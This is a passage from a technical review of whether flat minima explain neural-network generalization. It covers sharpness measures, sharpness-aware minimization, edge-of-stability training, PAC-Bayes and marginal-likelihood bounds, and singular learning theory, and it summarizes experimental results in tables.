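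Average and worst-case sharpness can rank two networks differently. Suppose one network has the coefficients 3, 0 and 0, and another has 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The first is flatter on average because its coefficients sum to 3 rather than 4.5, but the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest coefficient is 1.5 rather than 3. Average sharpness is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if every input matters a little.

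Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks on a problem in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Average-case sharpness had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while worst-case sharpness could even rank the networks in the opposite order. Choosing the right version therefore required knowing that most of the coefficients were zero. Nobody knows the corresponding fact about photographs or text, and the researchers consider it extremely hard to find a suitable measure for transformers on such data.

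These comparisons rule out the general claim that flatter minima generalize better. They don't settle how sharpness behaves in the largest models, because BERT dates from 2018 and is far smaller than current language models.

### Networks with equal test error

If two networks have the same test error, a measure that explains test error should give them similar values. The instability score of Zhang and Louis, mentioned earlier, tests this. For a measure with values C₁ and C₂ on two networks of the same architecture and dataset, with test errors at most one percentage point apart, the score is

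spread = median of |ln C₁ − ln C₂| over all such pairs.

A spread of 0 means the measure typically doesn't vary, and a spread of 0.69 means it typically varies by a factor of 2. Zhang and Louis report the median over six combinations of architecture and dataset. For each combination, they varied the step size from 0.001 to 0.1, used two optimizers and two stopping rules, and repeated every run with eight random seeds.

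The table converts the spreads into factors and adds the scores from the 2019 comparison, which used different networks.

| Measure | Typical factor between networks with equal error | Ranking score in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.00 | −0.154 |
| PAC-Bayes measure with scaled noise | 1.09 | 0.284 |
| Flatness, 1/σ with scaled noise | 1.27 | 0.315 |
| Flatness, 1/σ with equal noise on all weights | 1.52 | 0.346 |
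| PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise | 1.68 | 0.360 |
| Norm of the weights | 2.45 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 2.92 | 0.311 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4.08 | −0.341 |

Random seeds cause little of this variation. A second version of the score subtracts the spread among pairs that differ only in their seed from the spread among pairs trained with different settings. With equal noise, this excess is 0.503 for flatness, a factor of about 1.65, and 0.638 for the PAC-Bayes measure, a factor of 1.89. With scaled noise, it is only 0.284 for flatness and 0.088 for the PAC-Bayes measure.

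The number of weights gets a perfect score because both networks in every pair have the same architecture, so C₁ and C₂ are always equal. This also means it can't be used to distinguish the networks in any pair, even when their test errors differ. When the architecture varies, the weight count tends to rank networks in the wrong order. In Jiang's comparison, deeper networks had more weights but usually smaller gaps, so the weight count scored −0.91 for depth.

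Among the four flatness and PAC-Bayes measures in the table, too, the more stable ones have lower ranking scores. The most stable of the four may be stable partly because of the number of weights. With scaled noise, as in the width test, each weight adds to the KL divergence, and both networks have the same number of weights.

Squaring a measure changes its score, even though it doesn't change how the measure ranks networks. Flatness with equal noise typically varies by a factor of 1.52 when written as 1/σ, but by a factor of 2.31 when written as 1/σ². A fairer score would compare the variation among networks with equal error to the variation among networks with different errors. A factor of 1.5 matters little if the measure differs by a factor of 100 between networks with low and high test error, but it matters a lot if the measure differs by a factor of 2.

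One objection to the score is that a measure should change with the optimizer. Zhang and Louis accept this when the optimizer changes the network's predictions, and object only when the measure changes a lot but the predictions don't. To separate the two cases, they compare optimizers at matched points in training, such as when each network first fits all its training labels, or they rescale a network's weights without changing the function it computes.

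This reply is convincing for rescaled networks, which make identical predictions. It is weaker for the spread score, which only requires similar test errors. Two networks can each misclassify 10% of the test images and still disagree on up to 20% of them. If a measure gives them different values, those values might reflect a real difference between their functions. That difference would not help explain their test error, but it might matter on other data, as it did for the BERT models that performed alike on MNLI and very differently on HANS.

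## Does training toward flat minima show that flatness causes generalization?

Comparisons of trained networks can show that flatness and low test error occur together, but not that one causes the other. A more direct test is to make a network flatter on purpose and see whether its test error falls. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a training method that makes networks flatter.

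### How SAM works

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low training loss L(w). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by minimizing

max L(w + v) + c × ‖w‖², with the maximum over all v of length at most ρ.

Here ρ is a radius such as 0.05, and c sets the strength of the weight decay. The formula comes from a PAC-Bayes bound whose penalty grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Foret and colleagues replaced this penalty with ordinary weight decay because its exact form depends heavily on details of the proof. The theory behind SAM therefore bounds test loss using both sharpness and the weight norm, as Neyshabur's bound does.

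Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction of g, to w + ρg/‖g‖. If the loss were linear within the radius, this would be the worst nearby point.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step from there, using the gradient from step 3.

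Each step needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. An exact derivative would also account for how the worst point moves when w changes. Foret and colleagues left this out to save time, and in an initial test, including it made the results worse.

The earlier two-weight network b × ReLU(ax), which fits its one training example whenever ab = 1, shows why this leads to flatter minima. Suppose (a, b) is near (10, 0.1) and ρ is 0.1. If ab is slightly above 1, SAM computes its gradient at about (10, 0.2) and gets about (0.2, 10). If ab is slightly below 1, it computes the gradient at about (10, 0) and gets about (0, −10). As training alternates between the two cases, the changes to b nearly cancel, while the changes to a add up and shrink it. b then grows to keep ab near 1, and the weights drift toward (1, 1), the flattest solution.

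Both solutions compute the same function, so SAM can reduce sharpness without changing any predictions.

### What SAM improves

The table shows some of the test errors that Foret and colleagues reported in 2020. They trained the networks without SAM for up to twice as many passes through the data, to make up for the extra computation in each SAM step.

| Network and data | Without SAM | With SAM |
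|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 40% of training labels corrupted | 31.2% | 6.6% |

The gain is largest with corrupted labels, which SAM seems to keep the network from memorizing. SAM also reduced sharpness. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

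However, SAM worked better when it searched for the worst nearby point on a few examples at a time instead of on many together. The theorem concerns the sharpness of the loss over the whole training set, so SAM may help by reducing a different quantity.

In 2026, researchers are still developing SAM, increasingly for language models. *Temperon* (2026) aims to match SAM's quality with a third less training time, and *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a less compute-intensive version on models including a Llama with three billion weights. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a more faithful implementation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

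*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies SAM in language-model pretraining. SAM did not always lower the pretraining loss, but the resulting models forgot less when fine-tuned or compressed. Raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final learning-rate decay had similar benefits. A simple explanation is that fine-tuning and compression both change the weights, and a flat model tolerates such changes better. This explanation doesn't require flatness to improve predictions on new data.

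### A useful regularizer and a valid measure

Cheng and colleagues explain that a quantity can be a useful regularizer without being a valid measure of generalization. Penalizing it during training may improve the resulting network even if lower values don't consistently go with better generalization across many trained networks. SAM's success therefore doesn't establish that sharpness and test error are strongly linked, though *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* cites it as evidence that they are.

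Weight decay shows that a useful regularizer need not be a reliable complexity measure. Penalizing the squared norm of the weights often lowers test error, but the norm is an unreliable measure because rescaling a ReLU network can change it without changing the function the network computes. Cheng and colleagues would expect a valid measure to make a promising regularizer, but not the reverse.

Besides reducing sharpness, SAM changes every step of training, and therefore the path the weights take and which function the network ends up computing. Any of these changes could be the reason test error falls.

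### Equally flat solutions that generalize differently

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested whether flatness causes generalization on a problem simple enough that the flattest solutions can be identified exactly. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and learn from 100 examples with the squared loss. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and ran SAM on one example at a time, which theory links to a low trace.

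| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes, given a suitable training set | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In networks without biases, the trainable constants added to each unit's sum, the flattest solutions provably generalize once the number of examples somewhat exceeds the number of inputs. The proof shows that flatness helps here by limiting a norm, the sum over hidden units of the length of the incoming weight vector times the size of the outgoing weight. Gradient descent with weight decay, which isn't designed to find flat solutions, also generalized perfectly on this problem.

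With biases, a network can memorize its training data without becoming sharper. The inputs are the corners of a 30-dimensional cube, and a unit with a bias can be active at only one corner. A network with 100 such units, one per training example, fits the training data and outputs zero for every other input. Another solution uses only four units, one for each combination of the two relevant coordinates, and is correct on every input.

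These two solutions have the same sharpness. When a network fits the training data perfectly, the trace depends only on the derivatives of the output at the training examples. In both networks, each example activates one unit, whose weights can be balanced so that the squared derivatives add up to 2√31, or about 11.1. Wen and colleagues prove that no perfect fit can have a lower sum. Whether the network generalizes depends on how many other inputs activate the same unit, and the trace doesn't measure that.

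In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse. Its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data.

With layer normalization, which here divides the hidden values by their overall length, the flattest solutions again include both networks that memorize and networks that generalize perfectly. Surprisingly, SAM still found networks that generalized almost perfectly. Since both kinds are equally flat, something other than the trace must have led SAM to the ones that generalize.

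These results don't contradict the PAC-Bayes theorem, because its bound also grows with the norm of the weights. If each unit's weights point toward its own example, the memorizing network with biases has a squared norm of about 113,000, compared with about 68 for the network with four units. The results do refute the claim that minimum sharpness always ensures generalization, though only for small networks on an artificial task.

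### Changing the largest eigenvalue

Nobody can list all the flattest solutions for ordinary image classifiers, but researchers can change sharpness and measure test accuracy. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) did this in several ways in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, mostly with a VGG network on CIFAR-10. Their dropout experiments used a fully connected network on FashionMNIST. They trained all networks to 99% training accuracy.

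| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger steps, with batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger steps and proportionally larger batches, with small batches | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Larger SAM radius, with batches of 5,000 | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Added batch normalization | Stays about the same | Rises with large steps, falls with small ones |

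With batches of 100, larger steps and a larger SAM radius lowered the eigenvalue and improved accuracy, as the flatness explanation predicts. The same changes still lowered the eigenvalue with batches of 5,000, but they no longer improved accuracy. Some small-batch networks were also much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues.

SAM lost its benefit with a batch of 5,000, which fits the earlier finding that it works better when it computes the worst point on few examples. But the effect of large batches depends on the architecture. SAM also lost its benefit with them in a ResNet without batch normalization, while it kept the benefit in a VGG network with batch normalization.

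These experiments show that lowering the largest eigenvalue isn't enough to improve generalization. Lowering it could still help, but the same change in training may also do harm that cancels the benefit. Kaur and colleagues point out that their results may not hold for other measures of sharpness, such as the trace.

### The edge of stability

The eigenvalue follows the step size so closely because plain gradient descent with step size η can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that networks trained on the full training set at every step usually end up right at this limit.

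When training doesn't aim for flat minima, it tends to increase the largest eigenvalue. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With an ordinary step size η, it rises only until it reaches 2/η. The weights then swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss sometimes jumps. The eigenvalue hovers at or just above 2/η, but the loss still falls over longer periods.

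Cohen and colleagues showed that the step size holds the eigenvalue down. They trained a small network with η = 0.01, for which the limit is 200, and after 6,000 steps reduced η to 2/300. The eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

Momentum changes the limit on the eigenvalue. With η = 0.01 and momentum 0.9, the limit is 380 for standard momentum and about 136 for the Nesterov variant. In experiments with both forms, the eigenvalue rose to the corresponding limit and levelled off. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with an eigenvalue close to 2/η.

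If one network has an eigenvalue of 200 and another has 100, the difference may only mean that the second was trained with steps twice as large. In the two-weight network, every minimum with positive weights computes the same function, but gradient descent with η = 0.05 can settle only where a² + b² is below 40. It therefore can't settle at (10, 0.1), though it could with η = 0.01.

The match is less exact in normal practice. With cross-entropy, the eigenvalue usually drops at the end of training as the margins grow. With small batches, it doesn't level off at a particular value, although larger step sizes and smaller batches still keep it lower. It also rises less at first when the network is wide or the task is easy. Cohen and colleagues make no claim about generalization.

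### Muon

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts every update to have roughly equal strength in all the directions it acts on. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SGD and Adam on CIFAR-10, using 64 runs per optimizer. The paper reports results for the best settings a search found for each optimizer, so differences in step size probably don't explain the correlations among runs of the same optimizer.

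When the step size was fixed, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and the generalization gap was 0.45 to 0.69 among networks trained with the same optimizer. This is some of the better recent evidence for a link, although even at 0.69, sharpness accounts for less than half of the variation in the gap. When the step size decreased during training, the correlation disappeared.

The relationship also failed between optimizers. The table shows average adaptive sharpness.

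| Step size | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.82 | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| Decreasing | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

With a fixed step size, Muon found much flatter solutions than SGD and Adam, but its generalization gap was not correspondingly smaller. With a decreasing step size, Muon's solutions were the sharpest of the three, yet one version of Muon reached 94% validation accuracy, compared with 92% for SGD and Adam. Čović and colleagues suggest that adaptive sharpness still partly reflects an effect of the optimizer that is unrelated to generalization.

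Muon also went well beyond the usual stability limit without becoming unstable, whereas Adam stays near it. For optimizers like these, which rescale their updates, the limit applies to the Hessian after a corresponding rescaling. The reason Muon remained stable is unknown, though Čović and colleagues suspect that its updates point mostly away from the sharpest directions.

### Regularized networks that end up sharper

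If regularization improved generalization by making networks flatter, regularized networks should be flatter than unregularized ones. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reported that regularized networks trained on CIFAR-100 tended to be sharper, with larger top eigenvalues, and to generalize better.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* extended this finding in 2025 with measures that don't change when whole layers are rescaled. It compared networks that started from the same weights and received the data in the same order. The table shows averages over ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 under each condition. Higher values of both measures mean a sharper network, despite the name of the second.

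| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Altered images | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The unregularized network was the flattest and the least accurate. SAM raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points while roughly doubling or tripling the measured sharpness. On TinyImageNet, however, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher-Rao norm.

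According to the paper, sharpness reflects how finely a network has to separate the classes. In a small experiment, networks learned to tell apart points on two concentric circles. Sharpness was higher when the circles were closer together, though every network classified all test points correctly.

As with random labels, however, differences in confidence may explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. The unregularized networks fitted all their training images. Those trained on altered images reached about 99% training accuracy, or 98% with SAM, so their training loss was probably higher. Networks trained with SAM alone also fitted all the images, but they were less overconfident on test images, which suggests smaller margins. Comparing the networks at equal confidence would show whether the regularized ones are really sharper. Without that comparison, the result mainly shows that SAM can work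 without lowering these particular measures.

### A guarantee for SAM that doesn't depend on flatness

*Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) proves a generalization guarantee for SAM using a different argument, based on how much the trained weights would change if one training example were missing. If they would change very little, the network can't depend much on any single example, so its loss on new examples should be close to its training loss.

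The theorem covers wide networks with one hidden layer and smooth units, in which only the hidden layer's weights are trained. It assumes that weights close to the starting point can fit the data almost perfectly. If the classes are also clearly separable, the expected generalization gap after about n steps on n examples is at most about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of weights does not appear in the bound.

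But the theorem requires a tiny SAM radius ρ. For T steps of size η, ρ can be at most 1/(ηT²), which is 0.00001 for 1,000 steps of size 0.1. Foret and colleagues recommend a default of 0.05, which is 5,000 times that limit. The theorem also allows ρ = 0, which turns SAM into ordinary gradient descent. In the proof, a larger radius only raises the upper bound on the gap, so the guarantee is strongest for ordinary gradient descent. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds don't fully explain why SAM often does better in practice.

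## What has to be added to sharpness, or put in its place?

For a network that fits its training data, the terms of the PAC-Bayes bound that matter are the expected sharpness and the penalty for distance from the prior. Neyshabur and colleagues plotted the two against each other in 2017. Jiang and colleagues later combined them into single numbers, which ranked networks only moderately well. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues asked whether combining the terms was the problem. They kept the two separate and counted how often both were lower for the network that generalizes worse.

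### Sharpness with a second measure

They paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, for sixteen pairs in total. The sharpness measures are the trace and the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, and a finite-scale version of each. All four scale the perturbation of each weight in proportion to that weight's magnitude. The complexity measures are the norm of the weights, the path norm, the product of the layers' spectral norms, and a norm of the network's outputs.

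To compute the output norm, Cheng and colleagues run every network on the same reference images. They subtract each image's average class score from its scores, because adding a constant to all of an image's scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared results. Any two weight settings that compute the same function have the same output norm, whatever symmetry relates them.

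The output norm also has a rough justification in PAC-Bayes theory. The KL divergence between two distributions over outputs can't exceed the KL divergence between the weight distributions that produce them, because different weights can give the same outputs. If both output distributions are Gaussian with the same spread, and the one produced by the prior is centred on zero, the KL divergence between them is proportional to the squared output norm. Real networks may not meet these conditions, so Cheng and colleagues call the norm a proxy.

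If one network is both flatter and less complex than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap, and guessing would give 50%. The rate excludes pairs in which one network is flatter but more complex, because ranking them would require deciding how much each measure matters.

Each setting fixes the dataset, architecture and optimizer. Cheng and colleagues trained at least 48 networks per setting, varying the step size, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept the networks that reached a training loss of 0.01 or less, which left 24 to 58 per setting. The table gives contradiction rates. For the finite-scale trace, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of half that weight's magnitude.

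| Networks | Trace, weight norm | Finite-scale trace, weight norm | Trace, output norm | Finite-scale trace, output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG without batch normalization, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
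| Wide ResNet, SGD | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalization, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled, SGD | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| The same four, SGD and AdamW pooled | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. The vision transformers and Wide ResNets learned CIFAR-100, and the other networks CIFAR-10.

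For ResNet-18s without batch normalization, the ordinary trace and the weight norm together give 49.5% contradictions, no better than guessing. Measuring the trace at a finite scale cuts this to 3.4%. Using the finite-scale top eigenvalue instead of the finite-scale trace gives 6.0%, so the choice between them matters much less than measuring at a finite scale.

The output norm helps most in comparisons across architectures. With the ordinary trace, it gives a contradiction rate of 4.1% across four architectures, against 65.6% for the weight norm. Weight norms probably aren't comparable across architectures that differ in size and normalization, whereas every network's output norm is computed from ten scores per image on the same images.

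Wide ResNets without batch normalization are the one clear failure. The finite-scale trace and the output norm have a contradiction rate of 31.3%, and the best of the sixteen pairs has 27.7%. A linear regression on the trace and the norm explains only 32% of the variation in the gap, and it predicts smaller gaps for sharper networks. With batch normalization, the same regression explains 95%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would fix this or a third factor is missing.

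### How much sharpness contributes

A low contradiction rate may apply to only a small share of the pairs. That share follows from the error rates of the two measures used separately. When the measures disagree about a pair of networks, exactly one of them is wrong. Let A and B be their separate error rates over all pairs, c the contradiction rate, and x the share of pairs on which they agree. Then A + B = 2cx + (1 − x), so

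x = (1 − A − B) / (1 − 2c).

The table applies this formula to Cheng's results.

| Networks and sharpness measure | Wrong, sharpness alone | Wrong, output norm alone | Contradiction rate | Share of pairs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization, finite-scale trace | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% | 67% |
| Four architectures pooled, ordinary trace | 68.9% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 21% |
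| Four architectures pooled, finite-scale trace | 36.1% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 54% |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalization, finite-scale trace | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 66% |

In the pool of four architectures, the ordinary trace ranks more than two thirds of all pairs incorrectly. The rate of 4.1% covers only the fifth of the pairs on which the trace agrees with the output norm. Where the two disagree, the output norm is right about 86% of the time and the trace 14%. In a regression, the output norm alone explains 81% of the variation in the gap. Adding the ordinary trace leaves that figure at 81%, while adding the finite-scale trace raises it to 88%.

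Sharpness contributes much more within some architectures. For ResNet-18s with batch normalization trained by SGD, the output norm alone explains 20% of the variation, the finite-scale trace alone 86%, and the two together 95%. But the networks within each setting differed only in ways that can affect the noise in SGD, and sharpness did best in earlier comparisons when networks differed in these ways. Varying data augmentation or dropout would be a harder test.

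### Large outputs and test loss

The output norm may also succeed for a reason that has little to do with complexity. Cheng and colleagues measure the generalization gap in cross-entropy, and large scores directly raise the cross-entropy of wrong predictions.

For example, take a two-class network that classifies 90% of test images correctly with a margin of 5 and the rest incorrectly with a margin of −5. Its test loss is about 0.51. Doubling all its scores leaves the test error at 10% but raises the test loss to 1.00, because the loss on a confident mistake is roughly the size of the margin. If every training image starts with a margin of 5, doubling the scores lowers the training loss from 0.007 to almost zero. The gap between test and training loss doubles, as does the output norm, although every prediction is the same.

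Ordinary training can have this effect too, because the scores can keep growing after a network has fitted its training data, as Zhang and Louis point out.

Finite-scale sharpness may have the same problem. Noise of half each weight's magnitude flips the sign of about 2% of the weights and substantially changes many others. If this makes many predictions wrong, the loss rises more in networks with larger scores. Both measures could then partly reflect confidence. Cheng's comparison would be more informative if it also used the gap in error, or if it first put every network's scores on a common scale, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did.

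Cheng and colleagues also didn't train any networks on random labels, so their results don't show whether these pairs pass the random-label test. The output norm might fail it. Two networks that reach the same training loss need roughly similar margins on the training images, whether their labels are true or random. If the reference images come from the training set, both networks could have similar output norms even though one has only memorized its labels.

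### How often random weights fit the data

Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound on test error replaces both sharpness and the norm of the weights with the probability that a network with random weights classifies the whole training set correctly. This probability is very small, and its size depends on the labels.

A simpler bound for a single function shows why such a probability matters. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. If the true error of f is above r, then f classifies m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − r)^m, which is less than e^(−rm). As in the proof for unequal priors, f gets the share P(f) × δ of the permitted failure probability. Setting e^(−rm) equal to that share gives, for every function that fits the training data,

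error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Many functions fit the same training set S. Let P(S) be the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. Now imagine drawing random weights again and again until a network fits S. The KL divergence between the functions found in this way and the functions of random networks is exactly ln(1/P(S)). For two classes, the resulting bound is

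−ln(1 − error) < (ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (m − 1).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set and, given that set, with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw of the network. With 10,000 examples, δ = γ = 0.05 and P(S) = e^(−1,000), or about 10^(−434), the bound limits the error to 9.7%.

This bound is useless for random labels, as it should be. Each random network gives the training images exactly one set of labels, so the probabilities of all 2^m possible sets add up to 1 and average 2^(−m). At that average, the bound for 10,000 examples is 50.1%, slightly above the 50% error of guessing. At most 1% of the sets can have a probability more than 100 times the average, and a factor of 100 barely changes the bound. The marginal-likelihood bound therefore passes the random-label test for any architecture, without measuring trained weights.

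Valle-Pérez and Louis use a Gaussian process to estimate P(S), because nobody can estimate it by drawing networks until one fits. As the layers of a random network become very wide, its outputs on any list of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances depend on the architecture. P(S) is then approximately the probability that Gaussian variables with these covariances have the signs the labels require.

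They tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. They argue that a good theory should predict how error changes with the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the training algorithm. Its predictions should also be close to the true error, efficient to compute and backed by a proof. The bound did well on data difficulty, training set size, architecture and closeness to the true error. It also captured the difference between average and max pooling in convolutional networks. The results on computation and proof were promising but inconclusive, and the bound doesn't cover the choice of training algorithm.

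Zhang and Louis tested the bound again in 2025. For ResNet-50s on a two-class version of FashionMNIST with 10,000 training images, it rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. They also rearranged the pixels of MNIST images in two ways. Using the same rearrangement for every image keeps all the information but separates neighbouring pixels. Using a different random rearrangement for each image destroys most of the useful information.

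| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Same rearrangement for all images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent rearrangements | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same rearrangement for all images | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent rearrangements | 44–46% | 50.4% |

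A fully connected network has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, so rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way gives it an equivalent task, and neither its error nor its bound changes. A ResNet relies on neighbouring pixels, so its error and bound both rise. The path norm was far less stable, ranging from 0.016 to 3,375 for ResNet-50s across optimizers and stopping rules.

The bound is stable, but it can't rank networks that share an architecture and a training set. P(S) depends only on those two things, so it is the same for all such networks, however they were trained. Ranking them was the most practical of the three tests for a complexity measure. The bound also can't explain why small batches or SAM improve accuracy. The marginal likelihood can therefore replace sharpness only where the data or the architecture varies.

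The Gaussian-process approximation limits the bound further. It describes infinitely wide networks, so it can't reflect the effect of width. It also misses feature learning, in which training changes a network's hidden features, and this can strongly affect how fast error falls with more data. Zhang and Louis point out that Gaussian processes closely match the performance of networks on the datasets they used. They treat the bound as a reference for testing other measures, and accept that it may fail with heavy data augmentation or where feature learning is important. Strictly, the bound applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, not to one trained by SGD.

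### When flatness stands in for probability

P(f), unlike P(S), can differ between two networks trained on the same data, so it can be used to rank them. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) compares P(f) directly with flatness.

P(f) is the size of the region of weight space that computes f, with more likely initial weights counting for more. Flatness describes the loss near only one point in that region. The loss should on average be flatter in a larger region, but some points may still be sharp. For example, rescaling the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the function and its P(f) unchanged but makes the loss about 50 times as sharp.

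The argument that P(f) should predict test error rests partly on how SGD behaves. Mingard and colleagues found experimentally that SGD reaches each function with a probability close to P(f)/P(S), the probability of getting that function by drawing random weights until they fit the training data. These probabilities vary by many orders of magnitude, so SGD is much more likely to reach functions that occupy large regions of weight space. If networks trained this way usually predict well, the functions with high P(f) must mostly predict well too.

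Zhang, Reid and colleagues first tested the link with flatness on a problem small enough to measure P(f) by sampling. The inputs are the 128 possible lists of seven binary digits, and each function assigns a 0 or 1 to every list, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, functions. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units and counted how often each function appeared. Sampling works here because a few functions are extremely common. They then trained the network by SGD on all 128 inputs and measured Keskar's sharpness for the 1,000 functions that training found most often.

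Flatness correlated well with P(f). The functions that give the same output for every input were the flattest and most probable. But most of the 1,000 functions output nearly all zeros or nearly all ones, so the result concerns only very simple functions. The experiment also did not directly measure test error, since no inputs were left to test on.

On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, log P(f) predicted test error more reliably than flatness did. Flatness correlated with test error under plain SGD, but the correlation was much weaker under some variants, including Adam and Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat minima. Rescaling a network's weights also broke the correlation, although flatness soon returned to a more typical value when training continued. Flatness therefore seems to be a proxy for P(f) when training stops at a typical point of the region. An optimizer that tends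 to stop at unusually flat or sharp points within the region can change the measured flatness without finding a better function.

P(f) is hard to use in practice. For image data, Zhang, Reid and colleagues treat two networks as the same function if they classify every training and test image the same way. Computing P(f) therefore requires the test images and the network's predictions on them, though not the correct labels. It also requires approximations such as Gaussian processes, because sampling is impossible with thousands of images.

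### Volume instead of curvature

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also measures regions of weight space, but by how fast their volume shrinks. For a tolerance t, the region contains the nearby weights whose loss is within t of the minimum. As t approaches zero, its volume usually shrinks in proportion to a power of t, sometimes multiplied by a power of ln(1/t). The exponent of t is the learning coefficient, λ.

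With a single weight, the volume is just a length. The table shows four loss functions, each with its minimum at w = 0.

| Loss | Length at t = 10⁻⁴ | Length at t = 10⁻⁸ | Learning coefficient | Second derivative at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100w² | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 1/2 | 200 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 | 0 |
| w⁶ | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0 |

For w², the region where the loss is below t runs from −t^(1/2) to t^(1/2), and for w⁴ from −t^(1/4) to t^(1/4). At the minimum, the second derivative is zero for w⁴, for w⁶ and for a weight with no effect, so the Hessian can't distinguish these cases, though the learning coefficient can. But the learning coefficient is the same for w² and 100w², even though the second has 100 times the curvature. It is therefore more a replacement for sharpness than a refinement of it. It counts the directions that affect the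 loss, with very flat directions counting for less.

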